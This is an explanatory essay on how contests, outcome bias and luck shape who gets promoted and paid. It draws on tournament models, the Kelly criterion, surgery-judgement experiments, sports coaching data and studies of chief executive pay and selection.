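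With two contestants, a less able one who plays safe wins only if the rival is also less able and the tie is broken in their favour, a 25 per cent chance. Gambling gives a 20 per cent chance, so everybody plays safe. The winner is able unless both contestants are less able, so the chance of an able winner is 75 per cent.

With three contestants, a less able contestant who plays safe has a one in twelve chance of winning. Gambling now gives much better odds, so the less able all gamble, while the able still do best by playing safe. The probability that an able contestant wins drops to about 67 per cent. The contest has more able people than before, but the extra gambling outweighs that benefit. Hvide and Kristiansen found that raising the proportion of able contestants can similarly make an able winner less likely.

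Their contestants can choose only between two courses of action. In *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2022) let contestants choose any gamble that leaves their average performance unchanged, and reach the stronger conclusion that beyond a certain number of contestants, adding more never improves the expected ability of the winner. They apply this to the choice of a chief executive. When competition among the internal candidates is already intense, opening the contest to outsiders increases risk-taking without producing a better winner on average. If outsiders are less likely to be very able, limiting the contest to insiders can produce a better winner on average.

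These results assume that taking risks carries no penalty, but in real companies it usually does. A manager whose project collapses may lose their job, and a colleague may notice the gamble before it pays off. Both possibilities should deter some people from gambling. How much the results matter also depends on how many promotions are available. In Madsen and colleagues' model, employees take too many risks when promotions are scarce, because only an impressive success will earn one, and too few when promotions are plentiful, because they need only avoid a failure. Madsen and colleagues therefore advise slow-growing organisations to reward people who take on routine work, and fast-growing ones to reward people whose experiments failed.

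In experiments, some people gamble more than the rules of a contest justify. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of the subjects did so in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Subjects took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, and when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had done. The second finding suggests that subjects were copying the winners, who in a tournament like this are likely to be gamblers.

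Attitude to risk can matter even with one rival. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) examines contests in which players spend resources to improve their odds of winning. It predicts that, if the prize is large enough, a less able but less risk-averse player can win at least as often as an abler rival. A laboratory experiment confirmed that a greater willingness to take risks could make up for lower ability. This is consistent with March's rule that variance does not matter against a single rival, because that rule concerns the spread of results, while the bolder player's advantage here comes from a greater willingness to spend.

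### What an overconfident winner does in the job

Goel and Thakor also studied what happens after the winner becomes chief executive. They found that moderate overconfidence in a risk-averse chief executive makes the company more valuable, but strong overconfidence makes it less valuable.

Shareholders can benefit from a chief executive who underestimates risk because of a conflict of interest between them. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each one to take on any project that makes money on average. A chief executive has a career and often much of their wealth tied to one company, and may turn down a good project because it might fail. One who underestimates the risk is less likely to turn it down.

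Suppose a type of project loses 2 on average, and the chief executive orders a report on one such project. The report deserves the same weight as past experience. If it predicts a gain of 4, the best estimate is halfway between −2 and 4, a gain of 1, so the shareholders want the project. If it predicts a gain of 1, the best estimate is a loss of 0.5, so they don't want it.

The chief executive also wants a reward for bearing the risk that remains after they read the report. In the table, this reward is proportional to the variance they believe is left. An overconfident chief executive trusts the report too much, so they underestimate the remaining risk and ask for a smaller reward.

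| Weight given to the report | Reward demanded | Report predicts +4 | Report predicts +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 2.0 | estimates +1.0, rejects | estimates −0.5, rejects |
| 67% (moderate overconfidence) | 1.3 | estimates +2.0, accepts | estimates 0, rejects |
| 90% (strong overconfidence) | 0.4 | estimates +3.4, accepts | estimates +0.7, accepts |

Only the moderately overconfident chief executive makes both decisions as the shareholders would want. The chief executive who judges the report correctly turns down a good project, while the very overconfident one accepts both the good project and a bad one.

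An overoptimistic chief executive expects too much of every project, whatever the report predicts, while an overconfident one who reads an unfavourable report becomes more pessimistic than the facts justify. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives also put too little effort into gathering information. The board dismisses chief executives who are far too overconfident or far too timid.

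The model gives boards a reasonable case for bold leaders only if a chief executive would otherwise be too cautious for the shareholders' interests. An executive whose options gain from success and lose nothing further from failure may not be too cautious. The model also measures only the company's value, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. A contest with many entrants favours whoever took the most risk, so the winner's overconfidence may not be moderate. The model is theory, and only data on real promotions can show whether boards choose this way.

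### When every bet stakes the last one's winnings

The managers in the opening example started each year afresh. The gap between bold and careful people grows much faster among founders who put the proceeds of one venture into the next.

If the coin in the ten-toss game instead comes up heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money, a player who stakes everything on heads each time has a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of surviving all ten tosses. Out of 1,000 such players, about six finish with 1,024 times their starting money and the rest have nothing. A player who stakes 20 per cent of their money each time can finish with at most 6.2 times their starting money (1.2¹⁰), and only by winning all ten tosses.

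Nobody, therefore, can become one of the very rich by playing carefully. If 1,000 all-in players and a million careful ones each toss their own coin, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the richest person at the end is an all-in player. Adding another million careful players would not change that figure. The coin is favourable and the careful players understand it better, but about six all-in players survive a policy that almost certainly leads to ruin, and they rank above every careful player in wealth.

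The 20 per cent stake comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games before other people hear them, but is sometimes wrong. Staking everything on each bet maximises the gambler's average wealth, but Kelly pointed out that a gambler who does this indefinitely is certain to go broke.

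Kelly instead chose the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet. This rule is now known as the Kelly criterion. For the 60 per cent coin and a stake of *f*, the expected logarithm changes with each toss by

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

For an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the long-run growth rate of the bettor's money is largest when the fraction staked, f, satisfies 0.6 ÷ (1 + f) = 0.4 ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any even-money bet, the stake that maximises growth is twice the probability of winning, minus one. At a stake of 40 per cent the growth rate is already slightly negative, even though each bet is favourable, and at 100 per cent the bettor loses everything at the first loss.

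Betting everything on each toss gives a higher average result than following the Kelly criterion. After ten tosses the all-in players have 6.2 times their stake on average, all of it held by the few winners, while the Kelly players have about 1.5 times. An investor who could back all 1,000 all-in players would do very well, provided that their coins were independent. For the players themselves, the typical result is much more relevant. A player who wins six of ten tosses finishes 22 per cent ahead by following the Kelly criterion, but loses everything by going all-in.

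Many people bet everything anyway. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that it would come up heads 60 per cent of the time and paid out real money, up to $250. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss at least once, some of them on tails. Overall, 28 per cent of the players went bust and only 21 per cent reached the maximum. Haghani and Dewey calculated that about 95 per cent would have reached it by betting a constant 10 to 20 per cent of their money on heads.

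The eighteen were not necessarily all foolish. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, showed that a larger stake, up to the whole amount, can be rational for somebody who has money outside the game. Losing $25 does not ruin a young banker. By the same reasoning, an executive with a private fortune can more easily risk a whole company, because its loss would hurt the executive less than it would hurt the employees.

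Kelly described a case in which his rule does not apply. If a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest average return. A division manager who gets a new budget every January, regardless of what happened to the last one, is in much the same position. Large risks can suit that job very well, because a bad year loses only one budget. If the company then promotes the manager to a post where each decision stakes everything it has built, continuing to take large risks can destroy the company.

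## Do people judge decisions by how they turned out?

In Goel and Thakor's model of promotion, the board draws the right conclusions from results, but experiments and records from professional sport show that real people often give results too much weight, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. The size of the effect varies a great deal, and it does not always favour the person who took the bigger risk.

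### The surgery experiments

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read one version in which the operation succeeds and, elsewhere in the questionnaire, another in which the man dies. They rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind it.

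The operation gives the man 13.8 more years on average (92 per cent of fifteen), compared with ten years in pain without it, so there is a good case for operating whether or not he survives. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven pairs of cases like this, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44 per cent of the comparisons, higher after a failure in 9 per cent, and the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the gap might have been larger if each student had seen only one version.

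Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant saw only one version and had to answer four questions about it correctly before rating the decision. In half the versions, the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

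| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects for psychology, although they come from a single scenario. Even after the man's death, participants on average leaned towards calling the decision correct. They also disagreed with each other much more after a failure than after a success.

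Aiyer and colleagues also found the bias among people who rejected judging by outcomes. Those people rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. But there were only 44 of them, and participants' average agreement that the outcome should count was above 4 on a five-point scale. Most of these online participants were judging as they thought they should, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, who mostly thought that outcomes should not count but were influenced by them anyway.

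### When a result is good evidence

The participants had some reason to judge the decision by its outcome if the physician knew something they didn't. Suppose the physician has examined the man and knows whether his risk of dying is 4 per cent or 12 per cent. Both kinds of patient are equally common, the physician operates on both, and an outsider knows only the average risk of 8 per cent. If the man dies, the probability that he was a high-risk patient rises from 50 to 75 per cent, so the outsider should estimate that the physician accepted a risk of 10 per cent. If he survives, the estimate falls only to 7.8 per cent. The outsider can therefore fairly think a little less of the decision after a death, but has hardly any reason to think more of it after a survival.

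In this example, though, no result could show that operating was wrong, because even a high-risk patient lives an average of 13.2 years with the operation, compared with ten without it.

If private knowledge explained the gap, the gap should be larger for physicians than for patients, who seldom know more about surgical risks than their doctors tell them. It was larger for physicians in both studies, but it was still considerable for patients, so private medical knowledge probably explains only part of it.

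Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this explanation completely in another experiment. They told 29 students that the physician knew nothing relevant beyond what the students had read, that nothing more could be discovered, and that other hospital staff performed the operation. They also left out the answers of students who thought outcomes should count. For the surgery cases, the gap was about 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, compared with about 5 points for physicians' decisions in a similar experiment without these precautions.

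The same students also predicted the physician's future competence, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. They rated physicians with good outcomes 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, and in 62 per cent of the comparisons they gave the same rating regardless of the outcome. A bias this small would seldom raise a weak candidate above a strong one, but it could affect the choice between two who look equally good.

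### Why people do it

Baron and Hershey suspected that people learn a sensible rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and then apply it where it no longer holds. They also tested whether people pay more attention to arguments that fit the result. For example, the 8 per cent risk, though stated from the start, may seem more important once the man has died. Forty-one students rated how important the arguments for and against each decision were. The results affected their ratings in this way when physicians chose the surgery but not when patients did, so selective attention can be only part of the explanation.

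Some people think of luck as a personal trait. One participant who believed outcomes should count wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions". ScienceBlog describes experiments with real random devices in which people expected past performance to continue and acted on that expectation. People who think this way have a reason to prefer a leader who has been lucky, even if they admit it was luck.

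The bias is stronger in some cases than in others. In one scenario, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of having cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20 per cent. An available X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients, so even a positive result would raise the chance to only 17 per cent. The result could not change the treatment, so the physician rightly skips the test. Students rated this decision −9.3 if the woman turned out to have cancer and −1.0 if she did not. When Baron and Hershey used the same case in the experiment with extra precautions, students disliked the decision almost equally whatever the outcome, rating it −11.0 and −10.5.

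### Gambles with visible odds

A gamble on a roulette wheel removes the doubt that medical cases leave about what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate people who had chosen between two options, such as $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The students knew that a fair wheel decided the result and that the chooser had no other information. They also learned what would have happened if the person had made the other choice. The ratings again ran from −30 to 30.

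| Smaller risk | Bigger risk | Took the bigger risk and won | Took the bigger risk and lost | Took the smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 9.3 to 15.1 |
| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 12.4 to 18.1 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 8.7 to 14.6 |
| 25% chance of $200 | 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 to 6.8 (all had won) |

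Winners of a gamble always scored higher than losers of the same gamble, by about ten points on average. This is a clear case of outcome bias, because no private information could justify the difference.

But whenever a certain prize was available, the students rated the people who took it above even the gamblers who won. This was true even in the first row, where the gamble was worth $240 on average and the certain prize only $200. The students rated the winning gambler highest only in the last row, where everybody was gambling.

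Outcome bias therefore makes lucky gamblers look better than unlucky ones, but it does not by itself make them look better than careful people. When observers can see the odds, their dislike of the gamble may cancel the credit they give for winning. Boards rarely see a candidate's choices laid out with the odds.

Students in the experiment also rated people who took the smaller risk about five points lower if the gamble they declined would have won. A manager who stays out of a boom can thus be judged less favorably because others who joined it got lucky.

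### Choosing someone to gamble for you

Rating a decision has no consequences for the rater, so Baron and Hershey also asked about a choice that resembles hiring. They told 111 students to imagine that a classmate would pick one of two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would pay each of them $20 and a black card nothing. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. The classmate chose each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning this, the students said how much money they would demand, or pay, to let the classmate make two more choices.

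Of the 56 students whose classmate won, 18 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 55 whose classmate lost, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 of the 111 students did not change their minds.

In half of the versions, the loser had played better than the winner. These classmates started with the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. If every proportion of red cards in the mystery deck was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from it raises the chance of drawing another to two in three. Switching after a win therefore lowered the chance of winning again to one in two. Drawing a black card lowers the chance of red to one in three, so switching after a loss improved the odds. Yet 13 students became more willing to rely on the winner, who had made a mistake, and 12 became less willing to rely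 on the loser, who had chosen correctly.

Only one of the students who showed the bias gave the classmate's results as a reason. One student showed the bias despite explaining that success "may well be random."

The students knew everything about the decks that the classmate did, so private information can't explain their answers. However, both the money and the classmate were imaginary. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by König-Kersting and others on financial agents, who invest other people's money. In that study, investment results affected how much people trusted the agents, even though the results were random.

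Employers do sometimes have a good reason to pay for results that partly depend on luck. If they can't see how hard somebody works, rewarding good results encourages effort. But under the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, pay should depend on a measure only to the extent that the measure provides information about performance. An employer who watched the decision and knew the odds should therefore not pay extra for a lucky result.

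### Shots that hit the post

Professional football lets researchers use real careers to compare successes and failures that differ very little. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied shots that hit the goal frame. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to *Skill vs luck*, their article about the research in The Conversation. They matched each scoring shot with failed shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch.

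According to a release from the University of Technology Sydney (2019), the players who scored and those who did not were equally good on average. Yet journalists and fans rated the scorers higher for the match, and coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next one. The scorers did not go on to play better.

The ratings are weaker evidence of bias than the playing time. A journalist may use a match rating to record what a player contributed, and a goal helps the team even if it was lucky. But a coach picking next week's team has to predict how well each player will play, and how a shot rebounded off the post doesn't help with that.

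The effect was stronger for up-and-coming players than for established ones, and stronger when the goal was critical to the match. A real sign of ability should count for more when a player has a short record, so the coaches seem to have treated the rebound as a sign of ability. If boards do the same, a lucky result will help most early in a career, when they have little else to judge by.

American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* compared players who scored from a very good chance with players who missed one. The scorers played an average of 67 minutes in the next game, and the others played 61. The difference helps show how large the reward is, but the comparison doesn't separate luck from skill as well as Gauriot and Page's does, because a player who scored may have struck the ball better than one who missed.

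Small differences of this kind may affect careers outside sport too. Gauriot and Page mention young researchers in the Netherlands who only just qualified for a postdoctoral grant. They later won much more funding than those who only just missed out and were 50 per cent more likely to become professors, although they had not published more in the following years. Later committees may have taken the first grant as a sign of quality, but the grant could have helped in other ways, so outcome bias may not explain the whole difference.

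### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Basketball coaches choose five players to start each game. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price used two decades of games from the NBA, the main American professional league, to examine when coaches change those five. A team that wins by one point is practically no better than a team that loses by one. In *The Blame Game*, an article about the research for Behavioral Scientist, Price notes that the one-point winners and losers won nearly the same proportion of the five games before and the five games after.

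Coaches changed the starting line-up after about a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, according to Brigham Young University's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*. Price estimates a 17 per cent difference at the boundary between winning and losing. The coaches had watched every minute of these games and knew the exact score, so a lack of information does not explain why they reacted to the win or loss itself.

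The researchers also looked at free throws, which players take unopposed. Each team takes about 25 in a game and scores from 75 per cent of them. A coach has almost no influence over the other team's accuracy, and betting markets could not predict which team would be luckier with its free throws. Luck alone still had a tiny effect on coaches' decisions. They were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up when opponents scored from 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70 per cent.

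A coach might change the line-up to satisfy an angry owner or disappointed fans, without believing that the old one was wrong. In that case the owner or the fans, not the coach, are judging by outcomes. Whatever the reason, Lefgren, Platt and Price estimated that the unnecessary changes made each team lose about one more game per season.

An earlier version of the paper by Lefgren, Platt and Price found the same pattern among American football coaches. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the basketball result and extended it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. It also found that the bias weakened over time in some cases, so experience or better statistics may reduce it.

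These coaches were revising their own decisions. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, studied how professional football coaches assess their players, which is closer to an annual review in an office. Coaches gave players sharply lower ratings after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, and three times as many players left. A player's ability cannot depend on whether the team narrowly won or lost, so such a large difference is hard to defend as a rational inference.

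### Dismissing the unlucky

A football manager's position is more like a chief executive's, because the club's owners can hold the manager responsible for everything. Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, analysed managers who lost their jobs mid-season in Europe's five main leagues between 2017/18 and 2024/25. Clubs tended to react to recent results rather than to underlying indicators of the team's performance, which they could have used. Van Ours therefore attributes the dismissals to outcome bias. But a club in danger of relegation needs points soon, and may hope that any change will help.

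Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?*, measured luck more directly. They counted a manager as lucky if an opponent's key players were injured and unlucky if they were all fit. According to *Outcome Bias under Pressure* (2024), another version of the study, this method shows how much luck a manager had, whereas most earlier field studies could only compare results on either side of a narrow boundary. Luck significantly affected dismissals, especially of managers who were already under pressure to perform. Bad luck accounted for most of the additional effect on those managers.

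Ferguson also describes the coaches as overreacting to negative outcomes. In the card experiment, where Baron and Hershey measured opinions before and after the results, wins and losses changed opinions by about the same amount. The surgery experiments cannot show whether good or bad outcomes have the larger effect, because every participant knew the outcome before rating the decision.

Organisations that mostly punish bad luck can still end up with lucky gamblers at the top, because they remove only the gamblers who lose.

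### Forgetting how often chance succeeds

To recognise luck in a record, an observer needs to know what luck alone would produce. In *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) tested this knowledge in 1,387 people in China and the United States, using practices such as predicting the sex of an unborn child, where a random guess is right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often guessing succeeds. Those who knew the correct figure often failed to compare an expert's record with it. According to the University of Macau's summary, this neglect is especially pronounced when people judge performance.

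Someone who predicts the sex of ten babies by tossing a coin will get at least six right 38 per cent of the time. A listener who forgot about the coin could mistake six correct predictions for a modest talent. If a fund manager has an even chance of beating the market in any one year, people make the same mistake when they credit the manager with skill for beating it in six years out of ten.

This error differs from outcome bias in the surgery cases, where participants knew the odds. Telling people the chance rate would correct the ones who underestimate it, but not the ones who know it and leave it out of the comparison.

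### What makes the bias smaller

Better measures of performance seem to reduce outcome bias. In Ferguson's study, coaches showed more of it when their objective measures captured less of what a player did. This supports part of the rational defence, because people rely more on results when they have little other information. But the overreaction to narrow losses shows that people can rely on results far too much.

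Experience may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that in medicine the bias is weaker among senior staff. They also describe 2016 experiments by Sezer and others, in which people showed less bias when the experimenters drew attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement. Baron and Hershey similarly recommended responding to bad results by analysing the decision again from the decision-maker's point of view at the time.

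## Do companies reward luck when they pay, hire and promote executives?

If an oil producer's shares double because the price of crude has doubled, the directors can see why and allow for it when they set the chief executive's pay or judge a candidate for promotion. Decisions about executives are therefore a test of whether organisations discount luck when it is easy to see and a lot of money depends on it.

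### Pay and the oil price

Pay for luck is executive pay that rises with events outside the executive's control. To measure it in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan first estimated how much of a company's performance an outside event predicts, and then how pay responds to that part alone. If a 10 per cent rise in the oil price normally adds 6 per cent to a producer's value, and the producer gains 9 per cent in a year when oil rises by that much, 6 of the 9 points count as luck. A board that filtered out luck would pay nothing extra for those 6 points.

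Bertrand and Mullainathan used three sources of luck. For about fifty large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, it was the price of crude. For companies that compete with foreign producers it was the exchange rate, and for a broad sample it was the average performance of other firms in the same industry. Among the oil companies, a 1 per cent rise in shareholders' wealth from any cause went with a rise of about 0.38 per cent in the chief executive's pay. When the oil price caused the rise, pay went up by about 0.35 per cent. Boards paid roughly as much for a lucky dollar as for an ordinary one, and the other two measures led to the same conclusion. (The industry average is the least convincing of the three, since an executive can take a company into a promising business or out of a declining one.)

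The paper's subtitle, *The Ones Without Principals Are*, hints at its favoured explanation, since a principal here is an owner who monitors the executive. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent, which suggests that chief executives are paid for luck mainly where nobody is watching them closely.

Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman went back to the industry in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?* (2020), with 24 years of data on 78 American oil and gas companies. A 10 per cent rise in the oil price increased executives' pay by 2 per cent. They found the effect in bonuses too, so it did not come only from the shares and options that make up much of an executive's pay and can rise automatically with the oil price. A bonus is closer to a judgement of how well somebody has done. The effect was stronger at companies with more insiders on the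 board. Pay also rose more when the oil price went up than it fell when the price went down.

Researchers disagree about whether executives' pay generally rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck. Executives whose pay follows luck equally in both directions share the market's risks with shareholders. But if their pay rises with the oil price and falls little when the price drops, they have a strong incentive to leave the company exposed to it. Garvey and Milbourn, in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2006), estimated that the average executive loses 25 to 45 per cent less from bad luck than they gain from equally good luck. So if good luck added $100,000 to an executive's pay, equally bad luck would take away only $55,000 to $75,000. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020), by Daniel, Li and Naveen, re-examined the question and found no such asymmetry. Davis and Hausman's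 result comes from one industry, so it can't show whether the pattern holds in others.

Companies can have good reasons to pay executives for luck. According to LSE Business Review's *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* (2018), it can make sense if the luck is likely to last, such as when a government policy that raised home sales this year will probably raise them again next year. One reason might be that good decisions are worth more to an oil company when oil is expensive, so the company gains more from keeping a capable executive and making them work hard. The economist Paul Oyer argued in 2004 that executives get better outside offers in good times, and that companies raise their pay to keep them. A board may therefore know that profits rose because of the oil price and still raise an executive's pay to match what a rival would offer.

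### Losing the job in a bad year

In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009. Boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's industry had done badly, and somewhat more likely when the stock market had. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of dismissal.

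This makes the dispute about asymmetric pay look less important, because executives whose salaries hold up through a slump still suffer from bad luck if they are twice as likely to lose their jobs. The higher chance of dismissal also gives ambitious managers a reason to fear risks they cannot control.

It is hard to say how much of the doubling is error. A slump can expose weaknesses that a boom hid, and a company in a shrinking market may want to replace a chief executive who was good at opening factories with one who is good at closing them. But an industry can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the chief executive, and boards evidently do not fully discount this when deciding whom to keep.

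### Lucky executives on the job market

If Oyer is right that good times bring outside offers, lucky executives should move to better jobs. Amore and Schwenen (2022), in *Hiring Lucky CEOs*, looked for such moves among the companies of the S&P 1500, an index of American firms, between 1992 and 2018. They counted 4,210 chief executive departures. Only 526 of the people who left became executives at another listed company, and 119 became chief executive of another S&P 1500 firm. The main results are based on 118 of them, because data were missing for one.

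Amore and Schwenen measured luck as each company's predicted market value. They based the prediction on the oil price, economic growth and the employment rate. They also included the company's profitability, size, industry and previous market value, and the chief executive's age and time in the job.

The score had no effect on whether chief executives left their jobs in general. But an executive whose score was one standard deviation higher was 0.29 percentage points more likely to leave for a chief executive's job elsewhere, which is 15 per cent above the average rate. Among those who moved, executives with a score one standard deviation higher were paid 26 per cent more in the first year. The extra pay came from shares, options and other long-term incentives, which were 46 per cent higher, while salary and bonus hardly differed. Luckier executives also found their new post about a year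 sooner and tended to move to less competitive industries.

Companies that hired luckier chief executives did not get better performance for their money. Firms usually became more profitable after changing their chief executive. Those that hired a less lucky one improved gradually over the following years, while those that hired a luckier one stayed level or slipped. There was a similar gap in sales growth and in market value relative to book value. Before the new chief executives arrived, profits at the two groups of firms had moved in parallel.

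A board that looks only at total gains could easily hire a lucky executive and then be disappointed. Two candidates' companies might each have gained 10 per cent, with changes in the oil price accounting for eight points of the first company's gain and none of the second's. The second candidate has probably contributed far more. If the board treats them as equals and hires the first, it should expect weaker results than it hoped for, even though that candidate is no less able than before.

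The new chief executives may make the same mistake about themselves. Amore and Schwenen found that high-luck executives who had invested heavily at their old company did so again at the new one, but found no such link among low-luck executives. Bocconi University's *Lucky CEOs Are Bad Luck for Companies* suggests that the executives, or the boards that hire them, credit the earlier success to policies that had little to do with it. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the research, Amore and Schwenen wrote that weakly governed firms have trouble getting reliable information about the people they hire.

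The luck score has a serious problem, however. In any one year, the oil price, growth and employment are the same for every company, and the formula gives them the same weight for every company. So when Amore and Schwenen compare executives who moved with executives who stayed in the same year, any difference in their luck scores must come from the formula's other ingredients, such as size, profits and past market value. One standard deviation of the score corresponds to a fivefold difference in predicted value, which looks much more like the difference between a large company and a small one than the effect of a good year for oil. They report that the results hardly change when they leave out the company and executive characteristics, but then only industry can make two executives' scores differ in the same year. The difference in pay did remain after they controlled for the old company's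 size and profitability.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's oil test avoids this problem because it follows oil companies through time as the price of crude changes. Amore and Schwenen provide decent evidence that executives from highly valued companies get generous offers and then disappoint, but weaker evidence that luck is the reason. They also softened their claim a little, from writing in their 2022 manuscript that lucky chief executives "lead to" a decline to writing in their 2024 article only that the two are associated.

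### Promotion from within

Companies fill more than 70 per cent of chief executive posts through internal promotion rather than outside hiring, according to research cited in *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection* (Rau, Wu and Ieong, 2025). Goel and Thakor's model predicts that the biggest risk-takers will win these internal promotions.

The first direct test was an unpublished paper by Li and Tong (2012), which Rau and colleagues describe. Li and Tong studied American successions between 1993 and 2007. When the old chief executive had retired quietly, overconfident insiders were significantly more likely to get the job than other insiders. When the board had just been through a painful dismissal, it stopped promoting them. The overconfident insiders who got the job invested too much and destroyed value, and boards dismissed them more often. This fits the model well and suggests that boards can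 learn, though apparently only after an appointment has gone badly.

But we can't easily tell from a study like this whether a board promotes a bold manager by accident or because it wants one. Such a study also can't rule out that success made the manager bold. Rau and colleagues wanted a source of boldness fixed long before anyone's career began, so they used exposure to pollution before birth.

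Superfund is an American government programme created in 1980 to clean up the country's worst hazardous waste sites. Many of the sites had been leaking chemicals for decades. Medical studies link exposure in the womb to impulsiveness, symptoms of attention deficit disorder and risky behaviour later in life. Parents could seldom have avoided it, since 88 per cent of the sites contaminated water and 82 per cent the ground, but only 5 per cent the air. All but two of the chief executives were born before the programme existed.

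Rau and colleagues found an American birth county for 3,001 of 7,890 chief executives of S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2018. They counted 734 as exposed because at least one future Superfund site was polluting their birth county in the year they were born. One of the 734 has an exposure of three because he or she was born in 1961 in Oakland County, Michigan, where three such sites were already active. To check whether exposure is related to risk-taking, they looked up pilots' licences and found that exposed chief executives were more likely to have one.

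Exposed chief executives were significantly more likely to have come from inside the company. If 30 per cent of otherwise similar chief executives came from outside, the estimate implies that only about 21 per cent of those exposed to one site would have done so. The pattern did not hold in companies where the founding family sat on the board or owned a large stake without managing the business. Owners who watch but don't manage may be harder to impress, much like the large shareholders in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study.

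### Decisions that can be undone and decisions that cannot

These people acted differently in the top job depending on the kind of decision. Rau and colleagues separate internal decisions, such as how much inventory to hold and how fast to collect bills, from external ones, such as borrowing and buying other companies. Managers get quick feedback on internal decisions and can reverse them, for example by holding a sale to clear excess inventory. External decisions are harder to reverse, and investors react to them at once.

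Exposed chief executives did well at running internal operations. Their companies took less time to turn spending on stock into cash from customers. Exposure to one site would cut a 50-day wait by about 12 days. Revenue per employee was about 5 per cent higher, and the companies sold more per dollar of assets. There was no clear difference in layoffs.

On the external side, they took more risk and got less in return. The table shows the estimated effect of exposure to one site, after allowing for differences between companies and executives.

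| | Effect of one polluting site | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt as a share of assets | +3.1 points | average 21.2% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −1.3 points | average 12.2% |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | +2.1 points | average 39.0% |
| Share price reaction when the company announces an acquisition | −0.6 points | +0.24% for unexposed chief executives |
| Operating return on assets | −1.2 points | average 4.2% |
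| Yearly return to shareholders | −3.7 points | average 22.9% |

The evidence on cash is weaker than the rest. The companies paid 0.12 percentage points more on new bank loans and 0.64 points more on new bonds, which suggests that lenders noticed the extra risk. Their acquisitions were also about five percentage points more likely to be in an unrelated industry.

Rau and colleagues' own measure does not support their description of the debt as excessive. They calculate how far a company could increase its interest payments before the tax savings from each extra dollar start to shrink. The average company could have paid five times as much interest. One site lowers that figure to about 4.2, so these companies borrowed less cautiously than others but could still have paid far more interest before reaching that point.

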